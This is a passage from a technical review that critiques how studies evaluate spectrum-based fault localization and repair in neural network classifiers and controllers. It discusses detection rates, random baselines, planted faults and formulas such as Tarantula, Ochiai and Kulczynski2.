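NP-SBFL-MGA changed its MNIST images the most, although its limit seems to be the strictest. The largest pixel change averaged between 44 and 47 on a scale of 255, compared with 25 for DeepFault, and the total change was 1.4 to 2.2 times DeepFault's. If the limit of 0.006 applied to the whole alteration, no pixel could have changed by more than about 1.5, so it presumably applies to each small step. In one printed version of the procedure, the method takes a step for every layer and then starts another round if the network still classifies the image correctly. It can therefore keep altering an image until the network misclassifies it, while DeepFault alters each image once.

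The CIFAR-10 results make it possible to separate the two explanations. DeepFault and NP-SBFL-GA have the same step size and limit there but choose different neurons. NP-SBFL-GA and NP-SBFL-MGA choose the same neurons but alter the images differently. These are the average accuracies over the three CIFAR-10 networks and three values of k:

| Method | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | 65.5% | 79.2% |
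| NP-SBFL-GA | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| NP-SBFL-MGA | 32.0% | 21.5% |

Changing the choice of neurons lowered accuracy by 5 points with Tarantula and 18 with Ochiai. Changing how the images were altered lowered it by a further 29 and 39 points, so most of the advantage came from stronger alterations rather than a better choice of neurons. The effect of neuron choice is itself hard to interpret, because NP-SBFL takes k neurons from each layer and so usually activates more neurons than DeepFault. With Tarantula on CIFAR_1, DeepFault caused more errors than NP-SBFL-GA at every k.

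Hashemifar and colleagues also tried NP-SBFL-MGA on four more image collections, of clothing, faces, traffic signs and everyday objects. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 43%, which they take as evidence that the method generalises. They ran no other method on these collections. The largest pixel change averaged 108 out of 255 for the clothing and 158 for the faces, or roughly 40% and 60% of the full range. Changes that large might well cause errors regardless of which neurons they were meant to activate.

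### What the detection rates measure

The main result for NP-SBFL is a fault detection rate of 96.75% for NP-SBFL-MGA with Tarantula, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. Hashemifar and colleagues describe this rate in more than one way, but the numbers fit only if it is the share of misclassified altered images for which the suspicious neurons were active, averaged over six networks and three values of k. The experiments had no known faults, so the rate cannot be the share of known faults found.

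They also report how often the suspects were active for altered images in general, whether or not the network got them wrong. If active suspects caused the errors, they should be active more often for the misclassified images. Averaging both sets of figures gives:

| Method | Suspects active, all altered images | Suspects active, misclassified ones |
|---|---|---|
| NP-SBFL-MGA with Tarantula | 96.9% | 96.8% |
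| DeepFault with Ochiai | 86.8% | 89.9% |

For NP-SBFL-MGA there is no difference, because its alterations activated the suspects in almost every image, including almost every misclassified one. With k = 1 on MNIST a larger difference was possible, but the suspects were active more often for the misclassified images on one network and less often on the other two. The detection rate therefore mostly measures how well the alterations activate their targets.

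A larger k makes this easier. The description suggests that one active suspicious neuron in each layer is enough. With k = 10, the suspicious neurons make up between a third and a half of each hidden layer in the MNIST networks, and the rate is at least 99.9% for every method and formula.

Hashemifar and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.90 to 1 between the two sets of figures and concluded that activating suspicious pathways strongly predicts failure. But the misclassified images are a subset of all the altered images, so the two figures would tend to rise and fall together whatever caused the errors.

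DeepFault's results on CIFAR_3 show how misleading the rate can be. It is 100% at every k with Ochiai, where the alterations caused errors in fewer than 1% of the images, and 0% at every k with Tarantula, where they caused errors in 4% to 14%. The neurons Ochiai ranks highest here may include some that are always active, which would be active for any misclassified image, altered or not.

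## Tests that change the ranked neurons or weights

To test whether the most suspicious neurons caused a network's existing errors, a researcher has to change the network without altering the images. The researcher can silence those neurons, repair only them, or plant a fault in a known place and check its rank. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done any of these on a classifier with both neurons ranked by the four counts and a baseline of randomly chosen neurons. The evidence comes from experiments that are similar in some respects.

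### Silencing the suspects

A researcher silences a neuron by setting its output to 0 for every image, then runs the test set again. If silencing the top k neurons corrects more of the original failures than silencing k random neurons, the top neurons' activity probably contributed to those failures.

A neuron that helps cause an error may still have fine weights, and the network may need it to classify other images correctly. For example, the neuron that detects a gap at the top of a loop has a weight of 2 towards the score for 4. For a badly closed 9, it outputs 1.5, and the network misreads the image as a 4, with scores of 7 for 4 and 6 for 9. Silencing the neuron removes 3 from the score for 4, so the network correctly answers 9. For a genuine 4, the neuron outputs 2, and the scores are 8 for 4 and 5 for 9. Silencing it removes 4 from the score for 4, so the network misreads the image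 as a 9.

A silencing test should therefore count both the wrong answers that silencing corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong, across all classes. Correct answers are much more common than failures, so making even a small percentage of them wrong can outweigh the corrections. If silencing ten neurons in MNIST_1 corrected 10% of its 340 failures and made 1% of its 9,660 correct answers wrong, it would correct 34 answers and make about 97 wrong.

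Setting a neuron's output to 0 can also cause errors even if the neuron carries no useful information. For example, if a neuron always outputs between 5 and 6, the later layers were trained only with values in that range and may produce errors when the value is 0. Replacing the output with its average over correctly classified images avoids this problem because it keeps the neuron's usual level and removes only the variation.

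If silencing a neuron doesn't correct an error, the neuron may still have contributed to it. Suppose the wrong class leads by 4 points, and two neurons each contribute 3 points to that lead. Silencing either one leaves the wrong class ahead by 1, so neither looks responsible when tested alone. Silencing also can't correct an error caused by a neuron that should have been active and wasn't.

*Repairing neural networks for image classification problems using spectrum-based fault localization* (Rashedi and Schupp, 2024) reports the closest published experiment. Rashedi and Schupp reduced the activation of highly suspicious neurons, rather than switching them off, and increased the activation of less suspicious ones. Mean accuracy rose by 0.68 and 0.46 percentage points in two scenarios and by 15.73 points for one model. The abstract reports no result for randomly chosen neurons.

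That comparison matters most for the largest gain, 15.73 points. A model that can gain that much was wrong on at least 15.73% of the images, so it may have been poorly trained or badly scaled, and many different changes might have improved it. The method also changes two groups of neurons at once. To show that the ranking caused the gain, an experimenter would need to apply the same reductions and increases to randomly chosen neurons, and measure accuracy on images not used for the counts.

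### Planting a fault and looking for it

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, point out that nobody can compile a benchmark of the causes of a network's errors, because nobody introduced those causes deliberately. They induced errors by stopping training early, but this affects weights throughout the network, so there is no particular location for a ranking to identify. A researcher can instead plant a fault in a known place by changing a few chosen weights in a trained network, then recompute the ranking and check the damaged neuron's position.

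The original failures remain and can hide the new ones. Duran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied a related problem in *What to Blame?*, using an extension of DeepFault. According to *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the 2021 study showed that analysing different kinds of misclassification together can give poorer results because one kind masks another.

In a made-up example of this, a network gets 900 images right and 100 wrong, and 20 of the errors are cats labelled as dogs. One neuron is active for all 20 of these, for 8 of the other 80 errors and for 90 of the correct images.

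| Failures counted | Neuron | af | as | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Cat–dog neuron | 28 | 90 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| All 100 | Always active | 100 | 900 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 20 cats labelled as dogs | Cat–dog neuron | 20 | 90 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| 20 cats labelled as dogs | Always active | 20 | 900 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Ochiai ranks the cat–dog neuron below an always-active neuron when computed on all the failures, but well above it when computed on only the relevant ones.

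In a planted-fault test, the same remedy is to count only images that the undamaged network classified correctly. The researcher should also compute the ranking before planting the fault, because finding the damaged neuron in the top ten afterwards is not a success if it was already there.

The test result also depends on how the neuron is damaged. Adding a large positive number to its bias makes it active for nearly every image. D* could then rank it first in an inaccurate network simply because D* favours such neurons. Changing one of the neuron's outgoing weights affects when the network fails but not when the neuron is active.

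It can also be unclear which neuron should count as faulty. Suppose neuron A feeds neuron B, and a researcher makes the weight between them far too large. The weight is usually assigned to B, since B multiplies its inputs by its weights, but it does harm only when A is active. Suppose also that A is active for 200 of 1,000 images and B for 900, and that the damage causes 100 failures, with both neurons active each time. A scores 0.90 with Tarantula and 0.71 with Ochiai, while B scores only 0.53 and 0.33. A good ranking would put A at the top, so a researcher who accepts only B would wrongly record a miss. Researchers therefore need to decide what counts as a hit before the test.

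Even a clear success at finding planted faults would apply only to faults of that kind. Results on planted bugs in Java programs did not carry over to real bugs, even though researchers knew what real bugs looked like. An ordinary classifier's errors may come from many slightly wrong weights instead of a few very wrong ones. Lyu and colleagues planted faults in known weights and ranked the weights with these formulas, but they used networks that control machines, not ordinary classifiers.

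### How often chance finds the fault

A ranking can put a planted fault in its top ten by luck. If a network has N hidden neurons, m of them are faulty and a researcher picks k at random, the probability of picking at least one faulty neuron is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the probability of missing all the faulty neurons. With one fault, the formula reduces to k/N. For 150 neurons and a top ten, that is 10/150, or 6.7%. With five faults, it is

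1 − (140 × 139 × 138 × 137 × 136) / (150 × 149 × 148 × 147 × 146) = 29.5%.

A random top ten would therefore contain at least one of the five faulty neurons in almost a third of experiments, but two or more in only 3.6%. So counting the faulty neurons in the top ten is much more informative than checking whether there are any.

Random selection does even better if the method marks more neurons, as NP-SBFL does by taking the top k from every layer. The last two rows of the table are for DeepFault and NP-SBFL on MNIST_3.

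| Choice of neurons | Neurons marked | Finds a single fault | Finds at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 of 150 | 10 | 6.7% | 29.5% |
| Top 10 of 160 | 10 | 6.3% | 27.9% |
| Top 10 in each of eight layers of 20 | 80 | 50.0% | 97.1% |

These figures apply when the faults could be anywhere in the network. If a researcher plants a single fault in the last hidden layer of MNIST_1, and the tie rule fills the top ten with neurons from that layer, the top ten will include the fault by chance a third of the time (10 out of 30).

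A single experiment proves little either way. Suppose a researcher plants 60 faults, one at a time, in a network with 150 hidden neurons. Random rankings would put the faulty neuron in the top ten for about four of the 60 faults on average, and for eight or more about 4.5% of the time. A formula that put eight in the top ten would therefore just pass the usual 5% significance test, despite missing the other 52.

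The same caution applies to methods that rank layers instead of neurons. The method in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* ranked the buggy layer first for 53 of 109 bugs, or 49%. The significance of that result depends on the number of layers, because a random order would achieve 25% in a network with four layers but only 2% in one with 50.

### Ranking weights instead of neurons

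Repairing a network means changing its weights, and a suspicious neuron has many of them. Hashemifar and colleagues note that DeepFault needs an extra step to find the faulty weights. MNIST_1 has 150 hidden neurons but 27,420 weights, not counting biases. A neuron in its first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, and a neuron in any later hidden layer has 30.

The four counts can't easily distinguish between weights leaving the same neuron. If a weight counts as active whenever the neuron before it is active, they all have the same counts and tie. Separating them requires some measure of how much each weight matters.

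Sohn and colleagues use two such measures in Arachne, their repair method. They are the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weight, and the forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron before it. Arachne searches only the weights leading into the output layer. For each misclassified image it takes the 20 weights with the largest gradients, then keeps the Pareto front, which is every weight that no other candidate beats on both measures.

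Suppose three neurons output 4, 1 and 3 for a misclassified image, and their weights towards the score for the wrong class are 0.5, 3 and 0.5. For weights leading to the same score, the gradient is proportional to the neuron's output, so the relative gradients are 4, 1 and 3. The forward impacts are 2, 3 and 1.5. Arachne keeps the first weight because it has the largest gradient, and the second because it has the largest impact. It drops the third because the first is higher on both measures.

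With ReLU, both measures are 0 if the neuron before the weight is inactive. Arachne and the hit spectrum therefore rule out the same outgoing weights as causes of an answer, but Arachne also gives the others graded scores. It needs no activation threshold, although the choice of 20 candidates per image is also somewhat arbitrary.

### Repairing only the suspects

Sohn and colleagues tested whether this choice of weights helps with repair. They used three deliberately undertrained image classifiers that were 85% to 87% accurate on their training images, and did 30 runs on each. In each run, they picked one misclassified training image and searched for new values for the selected weights. A run succeeded if the network then classified that image correctly and still classified a sample of 200 other images without error.

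| Network | Both measures | Gradient only | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 63% | 27% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37% | 20% | 0% |

On a third network, which classified clothing, the full method succeeded in 20% of runs, while using randomly chosen weights again succeeded in none. At face value, this is strong evidence that the choice of weights matters.

The random baseline was very weak, however. According to the experiment's description, the gradient-only and random methods each selected as many weights as there were misclassified images, in this case one, while the full method changed every weight on the Pareto front. Sohn and colleagues don't give the size of the front for single images, but with five images and 100 candidates it averaged between 4.2 and 5.6 weights, close to the 5.2 expected if the two measures were unrelated (the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100). The same sum for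 20 candidates is 3.6, so the full method probably changed three or four weights.

Changing a single random weight also has little chance of helping. If a network labels a cat as a dog, the score for cat has to exceed the score for dog to correct the error, and changing a weight that leads to the score for ship can't achieve that. In the CIFAR-10 network, 80% of the weights into the output layer lead to one of the eight other classes. For the 43 traffic signs, it is 95%. A fairer baseline would pick as many weights as the full method does, all leading from active neurons to one of the two relevant scores.

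The gradient-only baseline is harder to beat, since it does use the misclassified image. On the traffic signs, the full method's lead over this baseline is unlikely to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the full method had 11 successes and the baseline had 6, a difference that could easily be luck. In both cases, the difference in the number of weights may account for some of the lead.

None of these results tests a suspiciousness score. DeepFault excludes the output layer and Arachne searches only that layer, so the two methods have no candidates in common if a neuron's weights are its incoming ones. Sohn and colleagues restricted Arachne's search to save computing time, not because they had evidence that the errors started in the output layer, and they could still repair many of the errors.

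A repair can correct an error without changing the weight that caused it. Suppose a network's score for the digit 9 is 2a + b, where a and b are the outputs of two neurons, and its score for the digit 4 is 7. For a typical image of a 9, both neurons output 3, so the digit 9 scores 9 and the network answers correctly. If damage reduces the first weight from 2 to 1, the score drops to 6 and the network answers 4. Raising the undamaged second weight from 1 to 2 brings the score back to 9 and corrects the answer. But for an unusual 9 with a = 4 and b = 1, the original score was 9 and the repaired score is only 6, so the network still answers 4. Restoring the first weight would have corrected both answers. Testing on new and varied images can reveal some repairs that changed the wrong weight, but not if the two neurons' outputs nearly always rise and fall together.

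Some repairs just move errors from one class to another. When Sohn and colleagues targeted cats that a CIFAR-10 network misclassified as dogs, they reduced these errors by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, but the network then misclassified more dogs. On the clothing network, runs aimed at a single image lowered training accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points, or about 84 of the 60,000 images.

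Arachne provides some evidence that errors of one kind share suspicious weights. Over 30 runs on different samples of cats labelled as dogs, it selected 86 distinct weights, compared with about 163 if it had never picked the same weight twice. For random mixtures of errors, it selected 145 out of a possible 168. It also repaired 49% of the targeted cat images, but only 18% of the targeted images in the random mixtures. These results fit the masking that Duran and colleagues studied, although some overlap is expected anyway because errors between the same two classes involve the same two output scores.

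Comparisons of complete repair methods provide even weaker evidence about localization. *ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) targets a block, a larger unit of the network, searches for a better structure and better weights for it at the same time, and reports better results than earlier repair methods. A more powerful repair could produce that advantage even if the block were a poor choice, so the relevant comparison is with the same repair applied to a randomly chosen block.

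Deciding which repairs to accept as correct is also difficult. *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four tools with and without alternative repairs accepted. The best tool found a third of the documented faults on average (a recall of 0.33). When the alternatives also counted, the highest recall was 0.55.

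Accepting more answers as correct is fairer to the tools, but it also makes lucky guesses more likely. For neurons, going from one acceptable answer to five raises the chance that a random top ten contains one from 6.7% to 29.5%. Any study that accepts more answers should recompute its random baseline.

Recent work on repairing transformers, the type of network behind most language models, does use randomly chosen weights as a baseline. But it ranks neurons by how much their outputs vary and weights by measures like Arachne's, so it doesn't test the debugging formulas either. No comparable test of those formulas on a language model appears to have been published.

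### A fair random baseline

Eniser and colleagues matched their random neurons to the suspects by layer, which is a good start. When the experiment changes the network, the random neurons should also match the suspects in how often they are active and how strongly they affect the answer. Otherwise the suspects might have a larger effect simply because they are busier or better connected. For a silencing test, the procedure could be as follows:

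1. Use half of the test images to compute the four counts and choose the top k neurons. Keep the other half for measuring the effect of silencing.
2. For each suspect, list the other neurons in its layer that are active for nearly the same share of correct images, say within five percentage points.
3. From these, keep the neurons whose gradient is of similar size, say within 20%. The gradient here is how fast the gap between the two highest class scores changes with the neuron's output.
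4. Draw one neuron at random from each suspect's list, without using any neuron twice. Repeat this to get 1,000 sets.
5. Silence the suspects and then each random set in the same way, and count the corrected and broken answers.
6. Count the random sets that do at least as well as the suspects, add 1, and divide by 1,001. This is the p-value.

"At least as well" needs a definition before the test starts. One possible measure is the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones.

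Steps 2 and 3 should use only correctly classified images. If the random neurons were also matched to the suspects on misclassified images, they would have nearly the same af, which would remove the difference the experiment is meant to test. The gradient should come from correctly classified images because its purpose is to equalise the neurons' ordinary influence.

Small networks may not have enough matches. MNIST_1 has only 30 neurons in each layer, so a suspect with an unusual activation rate may have none. Widening the matching limits brings back some of the original problem, and dropping the suspect means the test no longer covers every suspect. A network with hundreds of neurons per layer would suit the test better.

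A second baseline requires no matching. The researcher shuffles which images of each class count as failures, leaves every neuron's activity unchanged, and computes a new ranking with the same formula and tie rule. The resulting suspects reflect any bias in the formula toward deep, rarely active or always-active neurons, but contain no information about the real failures. If silencing them works as well as silencing the real suspects, that bias explains the original ranking's success.

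Both baselines take little compute when the test silences neurons. Each set needs one run over the images and no gradient ascent, so 1,000 sets on a network the size of MNIST_1 should take minutes. Repair is slower because each set needs its own search, and every set must get the same number of weights and search steps. Ranking the neurons by gradient alone would also be useful. If a spectrum score beat random neurons but not the gradient, it would contain information about the failures, but an engineer would have little reason to use it.

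## Tests on neural network controllers

A neural network controller runs a machine by repeatedly reading its sensors and giving a command, such as an acceleration, as the machine responds. Two studies from 2025 planted faults in controllers and tested how well suspiciousness scores found them compared with random selection. Lyu and colleagues ranked weights using a method named SpectAcle. *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked neurons using a method named Tactical.

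### One verdict for many decisions

An image classifier gives one answer per test, which can be checked against a label, but a controller's commands have no labels. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) that testers can't tell whether a single command is correct, only whether the machine went on to meet its safety requirement.

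Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. Suppose the gap must never fall below 10 metres. In the made-up run below, the car in front has slowed to 14 m/s, and each command changes the following car's speed one second later. Neuron P holds back the braking and neuron Q causes it.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Command (m/s²) | Active neuron |
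|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 20 | 0 | P |
| 1 | 23 | 20 | −1 | P |
| 2 | 17 | 19 | −2 | Q |
| 3 | 12 | 17 | −4 | Q |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | −2 | Q |

The run fails at 4 seconds, but no single command is clearly the wrong one. Braking harder by 2 m/s² at 0, 1 or 2 seconds would have kept the gap above 10 metres if the other commands had stayed the same. At 3 seconds it would have been too late. In a real car the other commands would also have changed, because the controller would have measured a larger gap and braked less.

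A researcher therefore has to divide the blame for one failure among five moments and two neurons. Counting each neuron once per run gives P and Q one hit each, while counting each second separately gives P two hits and Q three. Neither count shows that P was the problem, so the ranking has to depend on how P and Q behave in other runs.

### How SpectAcle ranks weights

SpectAcle looks at every time step and computes each weight's forward impact on the command. This is the product of two numbers, ignoring the sign:

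- the weight's share of all the signals entering its neuron
- the gradient of the command with respect to that neuron's output

Suppose three weights carry signals of 3, −1 and 2 into a neuron. Their absolute values add up to 6, so the first weight's share is 0.5. Multiplying that share by a gradient of 0.4 gives a forward impact of 0.2. A weight gets a hit at a time step if its forward impact is among the k largest in its layer, so SpectAcle needs no threshold for a neuron's output.

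SpectAcle counts every time step in a passing run. In a failing run, it counts only the steps until the machine first breaks the requirement, and gives them more weight so that the run contributes as much as a passing one. If the violation comes halfway through, each of those steps counts twice.

A second version gives more weight to steps close to the violation. If the violation starts at time τ, a step at time t counts

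0.54 − 0.46 × cos(πt/τ),

which rises from 0.08 at the start to 1 at the violation. About 77% of the total falls in the second half of that period. In the cruise control example, P would get 11% of the blame and Q 89%, although Q was the neuron that braked. Weighting the last moments helps if the bad decisions came late, but it can also put the blame on a late attempt to recover.

Lyu and colleagues used Tarantula, Ochiai, D* with a power of 3, and two more formulas:

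- Jaccard = af / (F + as), which gives the same order as D* with a power of 1.
- Kulczynski2 = (af/F + af/(af + as)) / 2, the average of the share of failures in which the weight was active and its Barinel score.

In these formulas, the counts are now time steps instead of images.

### SpectAcle's results

The experiments used nine controllers for four simulated machines: adaptive cruise control, an engine's fuel supply, a steam condenser and a water tank. Six had learned to imitate conventional controllers, and the other three came from earlier studies. They were tiny, with 18 to 675 weights. For the ordinary networks, this count includes only the connections between hidden layers. Some machines had two safety requirements, so there were 13 controller-requirement pairs. Every controller passed all 100 of its tests before the researchers damaged it.

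Lyu and colleagues planted a fault by giving one weight a new value from a range 50% wider than that of the original weights. They kept the damaged controller if it passed between 10% and 90% of its tests, and otherwise tried again, up to 20 times per weight. They also made controllers with two to five faulty weights, mostly by combining these single faults, for a total of 6,067 faulty controllers.

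They measured the share of planted faults on the list of suspects as the list grew from nothing to 20% of the weights, and averaged it over those lengths. A random order scores about 0.10, because the list contains 10% of the weights on average. These are the scores for Kulczynski2, the best formula, averaged over the 13 pairs:

| What counts as a hit | All steps equal | Later steps count more |
|---|---|---|
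| Top k, with k at 10% | 0.290 | 0.293 |
| Top k, with k at 20% | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Top k, with k at 30% | 0.280 | 0.292 |
| Top k, with k at 40% | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Top k, with k at 50% | 0.239 | 0.251 |
| Any forward impact above 0 | 0.182 | 0.192 |

The value of k is given as a percentage of the number of weights that ever had a positive forward impact. At its best setting, SpectAcle scored about three times as high as random selection, which averaged 0.101. It beat random selection on all 13 pairs at every setting. At the best setting, its score ranged from 1.5 times the random score on one cruise control pair to 6.3 times on one steam condenser pair.

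The last row shows a second baseline, which Lyu and colleagues designed to resemble DeepFault. It also beat random selection on average, but on one cruise control pair it only matched random selection, at 0.10. On another cruise control pair it scored 0.27, better than SpectAcle at any setting.

Even a good score leaves many sound weights on the list. For the larger water tank controller, 95.5% of SpectAcle's suspects were sound on average, compared with 97.1% of randomly chosen weights. Even a perfect ranking would have had 84.9% sound weights, because a list of up to 90 weights can contain at most five planted faults. Running the 100 tests took about five minutes on average, and computing the ranking took another four.

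### Why the planted faults may be easy to find

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend largely on the length of the list and on the faults they planted. The way they chose the faults probably favours SpectAcle, because only weights with a strong influence on the machine could qualify. For the larger fuel controller and its first requirement, they found a suitable fault for only 79 of the 675 weights. For each of the others, 20 attempts failed to produce a controller that passed between 10% and 90% of its tests.

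A list of only these 79 weights, in random order and made without looking at any failures, would score about 0.71, compared with SpectAcle's best of 0.37 on the same controllers. Nobody would know in advance which weights to list, but forward impact also measures influence. SpectAcle could therefore beat random selection partly by finding influential weights, even if the pass and fail verdicts gave it no useful information.

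The planted weights may also be unusually large. If a network's weights range from −2 to 2 but most are between −0.5 and 0.5, a new value drawn uniformly from −3 to 3 has an 83% chance of falling outside that narrower range. A large weight tends to have a large forward impact in both passing and failing runs.

A better baseline would rank the weights by their average forward impact, or by size alone. The shuffling test described earlier for classifiers would also work here, with the verdicts shuffled among the runs.

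### How Tactical ranks neurons

Tactical counts at most one hit per neuron in each run. A researcher chooses one of eight activity criteria and checks whether the neuron met it at any point before the violation in a failing run, or at any point in a passing run. The four counts are therefore numbers of whole runs, as they are for ordinary program tests.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on 12 pairs of a controller and a requirement, using eight controllers for the same four machines. The controllers had between 15 and 60 hidden neurons. They planted one to three faulty weights by drawing new values from the original range of weights. They again kept controllers that passed 10% to 90% of their 100 tests. A neuron counted as faulty if one of its incoming weights had changed.

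This gave 3,504 faulty controllers. The researchers used 716 of them to choose the settings for each criterion and the other 2,788 for the comparison. Both groups came from the same original networks, so the test doesn't show whether the chosen settings would suit a new controller.

The score means the same as before, but applies to neurons instead of weights. The table shows its average over the 12 pairs and the seven formulas in the study.

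| A neuron is active in a run if its output | Average score |
|---|---|
| rises by more than a threshold within a time window | 0.211 |
| exceeds a threshold at some moment | 0.200 |
| rises steadily throughout a time window | 0.193 |
| stays above a threshold throughout a time window | 0.190 |
| is among the k highest in its layer at some moment | 0.181 |
| falls by more than a threshold within a time window | 0.176 |
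| stays among the k highest throughout a time window | 0.169 |
| falls steadily throughout a time window | 0.168 |
| Random neurons | 0.100 |

The best criterion scored about twice as high as random selection and beat it on 11 of the 12 pairs. Lyu and colleagues found that all eight criteria were significantly better than random overall, with a large effect. But three criteria scored below random selection on one cruise control pair, and four did on the larger steam condenser.

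On that condenser, three criteria scored exactly 0.0997. This could happen if every neuron met them in every run, because all the neurons would then tie. The chosen threshold was the lowest output that occurred in the tests, and a neuron had to exceed it only once in a run. Another criterion, which scored 0.17, required a neuron to be among the k highest in its layer at some moment. Not every neuron in a layer can meet this criterion at once.

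Another weakness is that Tactical, unlike SpectAcle, doesn't adjust for the length of runs. Its failing runs are shorter than its passing ones because it ignores everything after the violation starts. Suppose a harmless neuron has a 2% chance of becoming active each second. It will be active in 64% of 50-second passing runs, but in only 33% of 20-second failing runs. Tarantula gives it 0.34 and gives a neuron that is active in every run 0.50, only because the runs differ in length.

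### Why the two studies disagree about the best formula

Tarantula was the best formula for Tactical and the worst for SpectAcle. Kulczynski2 was the best for SpectAcle but fifth of seven for Tactical. This may be because the formulas differ mathematically in how they treat a neuron or weight that is always active.

The second column of the table gives the failure rate above which an always-active neuron ranks higher than the selective neuron from the earlier comparison, which is active for 60% of failures and 15% of passes. The places come from the studies' pairwise comparisons.

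| Formula | Always-active neuron ranks higher | Place in Tactical | Place in SpectAcle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | never | 1 | 5 |
| Jaccard | above 53% | 2 | 3 |
| Ochiai | above 47% | 3 | 2 |
| D* with a power of 2 | above 34% | 4 | not tested |
| Kulczynski2 | at any rate | 5 | 1 |
| D* with a power of 3 | above 14% | 6 | 4 |
| Op | at any rate | 7 | not tested |

The formulas rank in almost the same order in Tactical as they do by resistance to always-active neurons. This makes sense if many sound neurons were active in nearly every run, as the low threshold suggests. The damaged controllers failed between 10% and 90% of their tests, so most of the formulas would often have ranked such neurons near the top.

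In SpectAcle, the planted weights may have been nearly always active. Suppose a planted weight is in the top k for 95% of the steps in failing runs and 85% in passing runs, and a sound weight for 4% and 1%. If failing and passing runs are equally common, Tarantula scores the planted weight below the sound one, at 0.53 against 0.80, while Kulczynski2 scores it above, at 0.74 against 0.42. Tarantula's last place is therefore consistent with the planted weights often being in the top k in passing runs too.

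Lyu and colleagues explain SpectAcle's result differently. They think Kulczynski2 strikes the right balance between failing and passing runs, and that Ochiai and D* may overemphasize the failing ones. For Tactical, they conclude that activity in passing runs matters. Publishing how often the planted weights and neurons were active in passing runs would help settle which explanation is right.

### Repairing the suspects

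Both studies also tested whether changing the suspicious weights could repair a controller, using a search that tries many alternative values and keeps those that make the most tests pass. Changing SpectAcle's suspects fully repaired 11 of 12 damaged controllers and raised the other from passing 53% of its tests to 82%. For this experiment, Lyu and colleagues picked rankings that had already found every planted weight, so the results give little indication of how often a typical ranking would be good enough.

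Using the neurons Tactical flagged as suspicious, the search repaired all 12 damaged controllers and six others that had no planted faults but had trained poorly. These six passed between 53% and 89% of their tests before the repair and 100% afterwards. They are the only controllers in either study with naturally occurring faults, but nobody knows which neurons caused those faults, so the researchers could not check the ranking directly.

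Neither study tried to repair randomly chosen weights or neurons. The search for Tactical had a population of 40 candidate controllers and ran for 50 generations, so it could try about 2,000 combinations of values. In networks this small, the search might often have succeeded with other neurons too. The researchers also appear to have measured success on the same 100 tests that guided the search, so it is unclear whether the repaired controllers would pass new ones.

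The search may have worked around some planted faults without undoing them. Its 2024 version could only move a weight to between half and double its current value. If the later experiments kept this limit, the search could not have restored a weight whose sign had changed, and would have had to compensate by changing other weights.

### Whether recording activity over time helps

A controller's failure depends on a sequence of commands, so a single activation gives little information about it. Both methods record activity over a whole run, but there is only weak evidence that their more detailed treatment of time improves the ranking. In SpectAcle, giving later steps more weight raised the average score by at most 0.013. This improvement was small but fairly consistent, with better results in 63% of the individual comparisons and worse results in 32%. Raising k from 20% to 50% made a larger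 difference, lowering the score by almost 0.06.

In Tactical, checking for a rise in output scored only 0.011 more than checking whether the output ever exceeded a threshold. Requiring the output to stay above the threshold made the ranking worse, and it worsened further as the required time increased from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5 seconds. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the longer times are too strict, so too few neurons count as active.

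Most of Tactical's criteria still need a threshold or a value of k, and six of the eight also need a time window. The best window was 0.5 seconds for four of these six, 1 second for one and 1.5 seconds for the criterion that performed best overall. The researchers chose these three lengths because all four machines change their behaviour within about a second, so a slower machine would need other values. Recording activity over time therefore adds the arbitrary choice of a window to that of a threshold or k, although using k, as SpectAcle does, makes the cut-off independent of the scale of a neuron's output.

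Both studies list several threats to validity, including the choice of these settings, chance in the random baseline, mistakes in their own code, and the possibility that the results don't apply to other systems. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers averaged 100 random selections per controller for SpectAcle and 200 for Tactical. Lyu and colleagues also found that larger test suites gave better rankings for Tactical, with small but significant gains at each step from 20 to 100 tests.

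Lyu and colleagues leave two problems to future work. SpectAcle doesn't consider that a failure may come from a neuron that stayed inactive, and it doesn't test whether a particular command caused the violation. Such a test would override one command, keep everything else the same, and check whether the machine still failed, as in the cruise control example. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) had already done part of this in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They list a component's inputs and outputs in a table and search for a change to its behaviour that would have prevented the failure. This can identify the behaviour that caused a failure, but not the neurons or weights that produced that behaviour.
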